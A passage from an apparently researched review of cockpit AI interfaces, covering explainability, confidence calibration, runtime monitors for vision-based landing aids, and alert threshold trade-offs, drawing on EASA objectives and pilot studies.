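The explanation must also be valid (EXP-17), but EASA offers no method for demonstrating this. This may be the hardest requirement for a learned system to meet, because a plausible reason may not be the actual reason for the output. A model might propose a left turn because most crews in its training data turned left there, while separate software generates an explanation about storms. A pilot who checks the radar and sees a storm would then approve the turn because of the storm, which had no part in the model's proposal.

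EASA's objectives do not specify how the display should be designed. *Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, 2026) describes work at DLR on a crew interaction system that would explain AI-based results to airline pilots during their normal tasks.

### NASA's landing planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, which is planning software rather than a learned model, recommends runways to pilots who have to divert. In an early simulator test, many pilots chose long runways over shorter ones with better weather and wind, and those who chose poorly tended to crash. The researchers suspected that the display had not made the risk clear enough. In Dao et al. (2015), pilots found a similar NASA system effective but wanted better explanations for its recommendations.

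Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, asked 12 airline pilots to judge the planner's recommendations, shown with different amounts of explanation. The pilots worked through six diversions on slides, not in a simulator. The basic display gave the weather, runway and route for each option. A fuller version added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, such as 34%. The fullest also gave reasons, for example that the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing.

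The pilots trusted the planner significantly more with the reasons than with the basic display, and their safety ratings came closer to the planner's. Their workload did not change significantly. All 12 preferred the version with reasons, and one said it had helped them catch something they would otherwise have missed.

Closer agreement is an improvement only if the planner is right. In three of the six scenarios, the pilots had information the planner lacked, such as that a passenger was seriously ill. The researchers compared the pilots' ranking of the airports with the planner's, using a correlation in which 1 means an identical order. When both had the same information, the correlation rose from 0.50 with the basic display to 0.75 with the display that gave the planner's reasons. When the planner lacked an important fact, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.42.

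Neither change was statistically significant, but Ho and colleagues say the explanations may have been too convincing. They covered the weather and the runway, and nothing on the screen showed that the planner's calculation left out the sick passenger.

Sadler and colleagues tested the same three types of display in a more realistic simulation. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and had to find airports for six aircraft at once, under time pressure. Their trust in the system rose with transparency, as it had in the earlier experiment, and they checked its recommendations less. With the basic display, they opened the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time. When the display gave the chance of success, with or without reasons, they did so 28% to 44% of the time.

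The reasons seem to have had little effect on checking beyond the effect of the probability. The abstract also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often as transparency increased, but this effect was not statistically significant.

The pilots looked for alternatives less often when the display showed a low risk for the recommended airport. They explored other options about 38% of the time in that case, compared with 74% when they had no risk figure and about three-quarters of the time when the risk was high. This is a sensible way to use limited time. However, every recommendation was the best available by the planner's own calculation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pilots would have noticed a bad one.

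### An assistant that works through a checklist

NASA's planners made recommendations and left the decision to a person. *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that acts by itself. Four pilots took part at Cranfield University: two from the military, a commercial and test pilot, and a private pilot. Each was alone in a simulator configured as an Airbus A330, as if the other pilot were incapacitated. When the oil in one engine overheated, the assistant worked through the checklist for shutting that engine down.

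The display showed completed items in green and unfinished ones in amber. The item in progress was white, with a countdown during which the pilot could interrupt. The assistant waited five to ten seconds before it acted. In some scenarios, a voice described the actions or the throttles moved by themselves.

This display gave the pilots much level 1 information, but they found the assistant difficult to supervise. One said that with longer delays, "you're drawn to monitoring that to the expense of almost everything else". The same pilot watched a countdown finish, waited for the assistant to act, and then realised that the pilot was supposed to do the item. Others missed the normal cross-check, in which two pilots confirm they have the correct engine before moving a critical switch.

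The assistant also prioritized tasks differently from the pilots. An aircraft that loses an engine in cruise usually has to descend, and the pilots wanted to manage the descent and call a controller before securing the engine, but the checklist kept advancing. Nobody had set maximum continuous thrust on the working engine, so the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude. The display showed the next step, but the pilots needed level 3 information about how shutting down the engine would affect the flight.

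Interrupting the assistant switched it off completely. It was also designed to leave the most critical steps to the pilot, who then had to pick up a half-finished checklist. The pilots suggested much longer delays, or a button to start the assistant when they were ready.

The pilots had estimated the timings themselves during the design stage, but found them too short in the simulator. Designers should therefore be wary of estimates made away from the cockpit. The study's evidence comes from interviews with four people, which is enough to find faults in a prototype but not to measure how much each one affects performance.

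### The US Army experiment

A larger experiment led to a less favourable conclusion about transparency. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, tuning radios on spoken instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of the tasks and scored about 80% on them.

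Software estimated the pilot's workload using a model of how demanding each combination of tasks is. When the estimate got too high, the software chose a task to automate, and when the estimate got too low, the software chose one to give back to the pilot. The researchers varied two features of this system, and every pilot tried each of the four combinations for ten minutes.

The display and the handover of tasks each had two versions. The transparent display had an extra panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds for automating a task or giving it back, and settings to adjust how the software made its choices. The opaque display had only the switches. In a voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handover, the software moved the tasks back and forth itself and the aviator could not overrule it.

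According to the summary, transparent displays raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35), and opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005, η² = .29). Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and η² measures the size of the effect from 0 to 1. Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = .098). Voluntary handover preserved comprehension (p < .001, η² = .58) and improved trust (p = .002, η² = .34).

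These figures come from combined scores, each merging seven to ten measures. The two features also interacted for both workload (p = .006) and situation awareness (p = .012). Vogl and colleagues concluded that opaque displays with voluntary handover were best overall and that transparent displays with forced handover were worst.

The averages for the individual measures do not support all of this. In the table, higher numbers are better except in the last two rows. The researchers reversed some scores so that a higher number meant more workload or more trust, but the table shows those scores in their original direction.

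| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (%) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score (%) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
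| NASA-TLX workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Comprehension was better with the opaque displays, as the summary states, but projection was much better with the transparent ones. The aviators also multitasked more efficiently and scored higher on the warning lights with the transparent displays. These were the only two workload measures that differed significantly between the displays, and the reversed scores appear to have been read the wrong way round in the summary. The aviators' own ratings of their workload did not differ. The experiment doesn't establish that transparency raised workload, so the paper's advice to make opaque displays the default is weakly supported.

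The case for voluntary handover is stronger, because comprehension was higher with it on both types of display. However, one comprehension question was about which tasks had recently been automated, and an aviator who had just pressed the switch would know the answer. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handover, perhaps because each decision took some of the aviators' attention.

The aviators' trust ratings did not differ, so the trust result depends on where they looked. They spent less time looking at the automated fuel task under voluntary handover, which the researchers took as a sign of trust. But aviators who could get the task back without warning had good reason to watch it, even if they trusted the automation. The automation was also equally accurate throughout, so the experiment could not test whether the aviators relied on it more when it was more accurate.

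A desktop task battery can't reproduce the motion, stress or consequences of a flight, and the researchers want to repeat the work in better simulators and in aircraft. The panel's content also matters. It explained how the software shared out the tasks, and the aviators had to read it while doing four busy tasks. An explanation of a reroute might instead save the crew work, such as comparing the route with the radar.

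### Is more transparency better?

Sadler and colleagues note that transparency increased trust in some earlier experiments but had no effect in others. Vogl and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues and other recent work, accept that transparency can improve comprehension. However, they warn that the effort of scanning another panel may outweigh the benefit.

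Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's success, because a good explanation should make pilots trust a bad recommendation less. A better test would be whether pilots accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones. Among these experiments, only the one by Ho and colleagues came close to such a test, in scenarios where the planner lacked a fact. In those scenarios, showing pilots the planner's reasons may have made their decisions worse.

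*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of transparency exposing a mistake. Controllers watched two automated agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. The controllers saw that Hawk was treating one aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another, although it was only 12 knots faster. They considered the difference negligible and concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

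Falcon also displayed its complete plans for the aircraft involved. The controllers saw the benefit of this but found Falcon harder to interpret. Seeing the agents' reasoning didn't guarantee trust, and the controllers became more negative when they saw an agent repeat a failure. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers were observing the traffic without being responsible for it.

The marked aircraft suggest a way to explain a decision without adding much to read. An assistant could highlight the storms it is avoiding on a navigation display, and a pilot who knew of another storm might notice at once that it was missing. In NASA's medical scenario, a line reading "passenger's condition not considered" would probably have been more useful than another sentence about the runway.

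### Explanations on demand and by phase of flight

Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight, and EASA's EXP-16 also calls for explanations on request. But a pilot who suspects nothing won't ask for an explanation. The Asiana crew, for instance, had no reason to question the word HOLD.

The display should therefore always show the plan and its main consequence, while pilots can press a button to see the reasons. It should also show, without a request, when the assistant does something like change its plan, lose a source of data or start working from old data.

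Pilots must also be able to get an explanation quickly. Pilots in both NASA studies wanted fewer menus, and they suggested putting the risk figures on the main page and opening the approach chart automatically with each recommendation. If an assistant acts after a countdown, as Cranfield's did, opening the explanation should stop the countdown unless waiting would be dangerous. Otherwise, a pilot could run out of time to object while reading the reasons.

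For the storm example, a designer might divide the information like this:

| Situation | In view | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet cruise | New route, reasons, effect on fuel and arrival time | Rejected routes, data sources |
| Busy descent or approach | New route and its most important consequence | Reasons |
| Immediate danger | The action | Reasons, once the danger has passed |
| Pilot returning to the cockpit | Present state of the aircraft, then a timed list of what the assistant did | Reason for each action |

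The phase of flight is only a rough guide to how busy the crew are. Cruise is normally quiet, but Cranfield's engine problem happened in cruise and left the pilots with too much to do. Vogl and colleagues give low flying over terrain and poor visibility as examples of when to keep explanations to a minimum, and neither is a phase in the usual sense. A designer could use the phase to set the default amount of explanation and override it according to how long the crew have to make a decision.

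Either the pilot or the system has to change how much detail the display shows. A manual control is predictable, but it is one more thing to operate during an emergency. An automatic change needs no action from the pilot, but it could remove a line while the pilot is reading it. Keeping each item in a fixed place would help, because the plan would stay where the pilot expects it when the reasons for it disappear from the display.

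A pilot returning from rest needs information in a different order, starting with the aircraft's current state. Cranfield's prototype could recall the assistant's earlier actions with the time of each. But if one engine has been shut down and the aircraft is descending, the pilot needs to know that before reading how it happened.

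## Showing how sure the AI is

Confidence is an AI system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. A system's past record can't replace this estimate. If a fuel-leak detector has been right in 70% of cases, the crew still don't know whether today's message is right. A confidence figure for each message could help them judge, provided that it is accurate and they know how to use it.

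### Where a confidence figure comes from

The cheapest source is the model itself. A model that chooses between several answers computes a raw score z for each one, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A leak detector might output 0.90 for a leak, 0.08 for an imbalance and 0.02 for a faulty gauge. The formula that produces these scores doesn't ensure that they match how often the model is right, even though they look like probabilities. The scores must also add up to 1 across the causes in the training data, so a fault that isn't one of those causes could still produce 0.90 for a leak. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive confidence in wrong outputs among the known weaknesses of deep neural networks.

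Developers can also train several models and measure how much their outputs differ. If three of five detectors indicate a leak and two indicate an imbalance, the crew have reason to be careful. But models trained on the same recordings can share weaknesses, so all five may give the same wrong answer.

A range is more useful than a confidence score for a quantity such as the fuel left at landing. To produce one with conformal prediction, the developer runs the finished model on examples it was not trained on, records the errors, and finds the margin that covers, say, 95% of them. If the margin is 300 kg, a forecast of 2,900 kg becomes 2,600 to 3,200 kg. The 95% holds only on average, and only for flights that resemble the examples. The simplest version of the method would show the same margin for a new engine type even if the errors had doubled.

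Scores, ensembles and ranges can therefore all look reassuring on unfamiliar inputs. A separate monitor can check whether the inputs lie within the system's operational design domain. Dario and colleagues built one for a model that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles. Engineers can verify such rules more easily than a learned model.

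The domain also required clear daylight and good weather, but the image data included no weather records, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. Adding fog or blur to the images did not change those readings, so the monitor could not detect it. A second monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and level of detail with those of the training images. This kind of monitor can catch fog, but it may reject an unusual image that the model would have handled correctly. It can also accept a normal-looking image that the model gets wrong, so the researchers added a third monitor, which looks for unusual values inside the model after it has processed the image.

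The training data can also fail to match the domain's written definition. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the domain, and the researchers removed the rest.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Outputs with a stated confidence of 0.9 should be right 90% of the time, and a 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time. To measure calibration, developers sort test outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

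ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total number of outputs. Suppose a system gives 200 outputs with a confidence of 0.9, of which 150 are right, and 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. Accuracy in the second is 0.60, so there is no gap. The error is (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10.

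The gap matters even though it sounds small, because all of it is in the bin that pilots are least likely to question. They would expect one in ten outputs there to be wrong, but one in four would be.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence either. The same system was right 210 times out of 300, so if it had stated 0.7 every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but the crew couldn't have used the figure to judge which outputs were more likely to be right. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day. The paper therefore also measures sharpness, or how narrow the stated uncertainties are.

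Good calibration on average can also hide overconfidence in particular conditions. Suppose a system states a confidence of 0.8 in each of 100 cases, half by day and half at night. If it is right in all 50 daytime cases but only 30 of the 50 night cases, its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy of 80% but is well above its 60% accuracy at night.

### A vision-based landing aid

Valentin and colleagues built a system that calculates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. A neural network locates the four runway corners in the image and outputs a standard deviation for each, which estimates the typical size of the error in that corner's location. Training penalized large errors, especially when the standard deviation was small, and also penalized standard deviations that were larger than necessary. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best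 fit the corners, giving less weight to those with larger standard deviations.

The most accurate version located the corners to within half a pixel on average. The researchers checked the calibration of a different version and found it good but slightly overconfident. They suggested increasing that version's standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use.

They did not rely on these figures alone, because the network could be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images. They added a check adapted from satellite navigation, which works as follows:

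1. From the calculated aircraft position, the software works out where the real corners should appear in the image.
2. It compares these points with the corners that the network found, and divides each difference by the stated uncertainty.
3. It squares and adds the results. If the total is too large for chance to explain, it rejects the measurement.

The four corners of the runway give eight image coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates for checking. In one image, the network put the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position could make a runway of the known length look like that, so the software could reject the result. When the researchers put the same error into all their validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

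The check can miss corner errors that are consistent with each other. If the network locked on to a parallel runway of the same size, for example, the corners would fit perfectly and the measurement would pass. The check also depends on calibration, because it rejects good measurements when the stated uncertainties are too small and accepts bad ones when they are too large. The paper recommends slight underconfidence, meaning slightly overstated uncertainties, to keep the check sensitive, but this contradicts its own analysis. Its tests used images already cropped to the runway, and it calls for more validation on real-world images.

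The display should give the aircraft's position with its uncertainty, such as "12 m left of centreline, ± 4 m", because a pilot has no use for the uncertainty of a runway corner. It should also flag whether the measurement passed the check. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) compares three ways of turning uncertainty about the corners into uncertainty about position. The conversion matters most at low altitude, where a small error in the image can cause a large error in position.

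An AI system's confidence can affect the flight even if the pilot never sees it. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a landing system that combines the camera's measurements with those of other sensors, using the estimated uncertainty of each. If the system underestimated the camera's uncertainty, it would give the camera too much weight and more accurate sensors too little. The paper attributes the system's good calibration on landing images partly to the limited variety of those images. An assistant that recommends diversion airports must handle far more varied situations, so its confidence will probably be harder to calibrate.

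### Pilots in simulated icing

The best evidence that pilots can use confidence information comes from experiments on icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite recoveries, so following a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, a display of the icing condition, or a display that told them what to do. Pilots with an accurate aid did better than pilots without one, but those given inaccurate information did worse, particularly if the display gave commands.

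McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots a decision aid's confidence would help them recognise when the aid was wrong. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task, updated continually.

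Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) adds that pilots who saw only the overall figure of 70% made about twice as many errors. These pilots also followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy.

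The reversals may be the most useful result. Low or falling confidence gives a pilot reason to doubt a particular diagnosis, which an overall figure of 70% does not, and a pilot who already has doubts can abandon a failing recovery sooner.

The experiment doesn't show whether the confidence display took up pilots' attention. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden, but Price objects that a task everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

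Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, tested the effect of showing a probability in another flying task. The display combined a weather radar picture with the estimated chance that a route would pass within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. Participants judged routes better with this estimate than with radar alone. As the estimates became more accurate, participants' judgements also became more accurate and their confidence became better calibrated.

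### When the stated confidence is wrong

McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as an accurate prediction of the system's accuracy, so their results apply to an aid whose confidence can be trusted. The evidence on miscalibrated confidence comes from non-pilots. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs. Each person chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence differed between them.

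| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 |

Overstating or understating the AI's confidence by ten percentage points removed about 40% of the benefit. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI, and 26% of those with the overconfident one, recognised the problem.

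In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their answers. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Participants followed fewer of the overconfident AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly. This suggests that developers should correct the confidence figure before pilots see it, because training pilots to discount it may not work.

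People may also ignore the AI's stated confidence. In an experiment by Price, 100 young adults chose insurance plans with an aid that showed its confidence in one of four formats or not at all. The format made no difference to their trust, and those who saw confidence information did no better than those who didn't. Participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, so they may have judged the aid by its record. A pilot who follows advice about a diversion may not learn whether it was right until much later, if at all.

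### Comparing formats

Price also measured how quickly people could read different formats. Thirty young adults identified confidence levels of 25%, 50% or 75%, first as their only task and then while playing a block-matching game. Without the game, a plain number, a partly filled bar and a scale with word labels each took about 1.1 seconds to read. A pie chart took 1.3 seconds, a cartoon face 1.4 and a colour scale 1.5.

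Formats that were quick to read were not always read accurately. The bar was among the fastest when people had nothing else to do, but during the game they identified only 4.1 out of 6 levels correctly with it, compared with 4.8 with colour plus a number. Adding the number to a pie chart cut the reading time during the game from 2.0 to 1.6 seconds. Price gives different values for some averages in different places, so small differences should be treated with caution.

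The table applies these results to the landing aid. Price did not test position ranges, validity flags or silence.

| Format | On the landing aid | Reading time | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Confidence 92%" | About 1.1 seconds | Treating 92% and 89% as meaningfully different |
| Band | "12 m left, ± 4 m" | Unknown; a filled bar takes about 1.1 seconds | Treating the band as a hard limit |
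| Category | "High" | About 1.1 seconds | Two pilots understand "high" differently |
| Validity flag | "Valid" or "Invalid" | Unknown, but it has only two states | Taking "valid" to mean "correct" |
| Silence below a threshold | Position disappears | Nothing to read | Missing the change, or mistaking it for a failed display |

For a landing aid, the band and the flag work well together. A pilot can compare ± 4 m with the width of the runway, but can't tell from "92%" alone what has a 92% chance of being true. The flag is for cases where the band itself can't be trusted. Using colour to show how sure the AI is would be risky in a cockpit, because red and amber already mean warning and caution, though alerts graded by likelihood use the same basic idea.

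These systems often discard low-confidence results without reporting them. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested discards any detection with a confidence below 0.695, a threshold chosen to balance false detections against missed runways. A pilot looking at an empty display couldn't tell whether the system had found nothing, had discarded a doubtful detection or had stopped working. A short message such as "No position: low confidence" would remove the ambiguity.

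### EASA's objectives and the question they leave open

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets six objectives for confidence and domain monitoring. The first four cover what the system must be able to do, and the last two concern the crew.

| Objective | What EASA wants |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | The system can indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | It monitors whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution |
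| EXP-06 | It monitors whether its outputs are within specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | It monitors whether confidence is within the level specified for operation |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions include procedures for responding to the domain and confidence monitors |
| EXP-19 | The crew are told about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action |

EASA expects explanations to include confidence "as needed", so the crew doesn't need to see a confidence figure all the time. Ryan reports that the agency released a newer version of the concept paper in June 2026, extending it to more autonomous systems.

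EXP-18 calls for procedures but doesn't specify what the crew should do at each confidence level, such as whether to accept, check or ignore an assistant's airport recommendation with a confidence of 0.7.

Whether a pilot should check the AI's advice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, L the harm from following wrong advice, and C the effort of a check that would reveal the mistake, with L and C measured in the same units. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is greater than C. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort and a wrong radio frequency does 5 units of harm. At a confidence of 0.9, the expected harm is 0.5, so the pilot can try the frequency without checking. If a wrong diversion airport does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100 at a confidence of 0.9 and 10 at 0.99, so the crew should check in both cases.

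One threshold therefore can't serve every output of an assistant. Crews can't do this calculation in flight either, so the manufacturer and the airline would have to do it beforehand and turn the results into procedures. For the landing aid, a procedure might look like this:

| Display | Crew action |
|---|---|
| Valid, narrow band | Use the position and cross-check it against other instruments |
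| Valid, wide band | Rely on other guidance; go around if there is none by a set height |
| Invalid | Stop using the position at once; continue on other guidance or go around |
| Outside the design domain | Do not use the position, even if the band is narrow |

Simulator tests would have to establish the widths and heights and show how the flag behaves near its threshold. Valentin and colleagues' system can process 30 to 60 images per second, so a borderline measurement could switch between valid and invalid faster than a pilot could respond. The designer could make the flag change to "invalid" immediately but require several good measurements in a row before it changes back.

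## When to alert: missed hazards, false alerts and timing

An alert turns an uncertain estimate into a yes-or-no message. A fuel-leak detector might calculate a score that rises with the evidence for a leak and alert the crew when the score passes a threshold. A small leak and a noisy fuel gauge can produce the same score, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

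Every flight with such a detector ends in one of four ways:

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alert |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of flights with a leak that trigger an alert, and the false alert rate is the share of flights without a leak that trigger one. Lowering the alert threshold raises both rates.

Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, plots the trade-off between missed hazards and false alerts as a system operating characteristic curve. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show the probability of a false alarm on the horizontal axis and the probability of a successful alert on the vertical axis. Each alert threshold is one point on the curve, and an ideal system would be in the top left corner. Kuchar's method models the vehicle and the human response as well as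 the sensor, so an alert that comes too late to prevent the collision does not count as a success.

The table gives five points on the curve of a hypothetical leak detector. It assumes that the detector's scores for flights with and without a leak follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. It covers detection, not the crew's response, and its numbers are for a million flights, 100 of which have a leak.

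| False alert rate | Hit rate | Leaks missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 6 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.00001 | 0.65 | 35 | 10 | 87% |

The threshold rises from the top row to the bottom. Changing it only moves the detector along its curve. To reduce both missed leaks and false alerts, the designer needs a better detector, for instance one with more accurate gauges.

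### Why most alerts for rare hazards are false

The second row looks like a good detector, since it catches 99% of leaks and stays silent on 99% of the other flights. But only about 1% of its alerts are right. The reason is the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs. With base rate b, hit rate h and false alert rate f:

share of alerts that are right = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

For one leak in 10,000 flights, this is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.0098. A million flights would produce 99 real alerts and almost 10,000 false ones. So 99% of alerts in this example are false, although a false alert rate of 0.01 is easily misread as meaning that 1% are.

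For half of the alerts to be right, the false alert rate would have to fall to about 0.0001 while the hit rate stayed at 0.99. Raising the threshold would bring the false alert rate down to 0.0001, but the detector would then miss 18 leaks instead of one, as the fourth row shows.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive car collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are so rare. The same is true of alerts in aircraft, which also have many detectors. One false alert in 100 flights may be tolerable from a single detector, but 100 such detectors would give a crew about one false alert per flight.

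### The cost rule

A designer might accept many false alerts because a miss is so much worse. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alert. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

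alert when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, the system should alert whenever the probability of a hazard, p, exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Just above that threshold, only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

For the invented detector, the total harm from misses and false alerts equals that of about 11,000 false alerts in the second row, 7,000 in the third and 18,000 in the fourth. The total is lowest at a threshold between the second and third rows, where the false alert rate is about 0.0024. At that threshold the detector catches 97% of leaks, but 96% of its alerts are false. Minimising this total can therefore produce an alert that crews learn to expect to be wrong.

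The rule has two weaknesses. It needs a calibrated p, and it assumes each false alert does the same harm, however many there are, although frequent false alerts may change how crews respond to real ones. If the false alerts in the second row led crews to ignore one alert in ten, they would act on only about 89 of the 100 leaks. The detector catches fewer leaks in the third row, but crews who still trusted the alert would act on 94.

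### How people respond to unreliable alerts

Repeated false alarms can make people less responsive to alerts, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. A pilot who knows that a system misses hazards has to keep watching the raw data even when the system is silent. The researcher Joachim Meyer calls responding to an alert "compliance" and trusting the silence "reliance". His use of "reliance" is narrower than the sense of acting on any output of a system.

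In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe compared misses and false alerts in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. About half would pass within three miles, and the pilots had to identify these with the help of an alert that was right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alerts in 80 cases. In the second, a lower alert threshold led to 4 misses and 16 false alerts.

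The pilots did better with more false alerts and fewer misses. Their tracking error was about 11% lower, presumably because they did not need to check the traffic display when there was no alert. They also told conflicts from harmless traffic much more accurately, scoring 3.38 compared with 1.89 on a scale called d′, where 0 is guessing. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large difference. One possibility is that pilots who waited longer saw more of how each encounter developed.

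The experiment is weak evidence for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts are expected to slow pilots' responses. Pilots took about a second longer with the false-alert-prone system when the tracking was easy, but the overall difference was not significant. According to the abstract, compliance fell. But compliance was measured by how fast pilots responded to correct alerts, and by that measure it rose for the ordinary on-off alert.

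The second experiment was also a mild test, because about 70% of its alerts were correct, compared with 1% for a good detector of a rare hazard. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their results to such extremes. In a dissertation on alarms in the same type of display, Colcombe found the opposite result for the other task, with worse performance when the alarm had a higher false alarm rate. Whether the extra interruptions from false alerts outweigh the benefit of trusting that no alert means no hazard seems to depend on the tasks.

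Air traffic controllers work with much less accurate alerts. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites a 2007 analysis by Allendoerfer and colleagues of 607 alerts about aircraft in conflict. The analysis classed an estimated 81% to 87% as nuisance alerts, which are technically correct but of no use at that moment. Controllers around airports did not respond to 44% of the alerts. In 67% of the cases where they did act, they had done so before the alert began. The unanswered alerts led to no errors, so the controllers were mostly right to leave them. The danger is that a controller may also leave a critical alert unanswered.

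People can also respond too much. Wickens and Colcombe cite research in which people kept following aids that were right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would have done better without them.

### Alerts graded by likelihood

If most alerts are uncertain, the interface can show how uncertain each one is. A graded alert might have one signal for "possible leak" and another for "probable leak", so that the crew drop other tasks only when a leak is probable.

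Early tests of graded alerts were encouraging. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that the alerts helped people respond while they were doing a hard tracking task, without affecting their tracking. In 2002, St. John and Manes reported that graded alerts made a visual search more accurate, but the people in that experiment had no other task.

Wickens and Colcombe added a middle level to their traffic alert and found no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with the graded alert than with the on-off alert. Pilots responded faster with the graded alert when tracking was easy and slower when it was hard. In the second experiment, the graded alert made them less accurate when tracking was hard.

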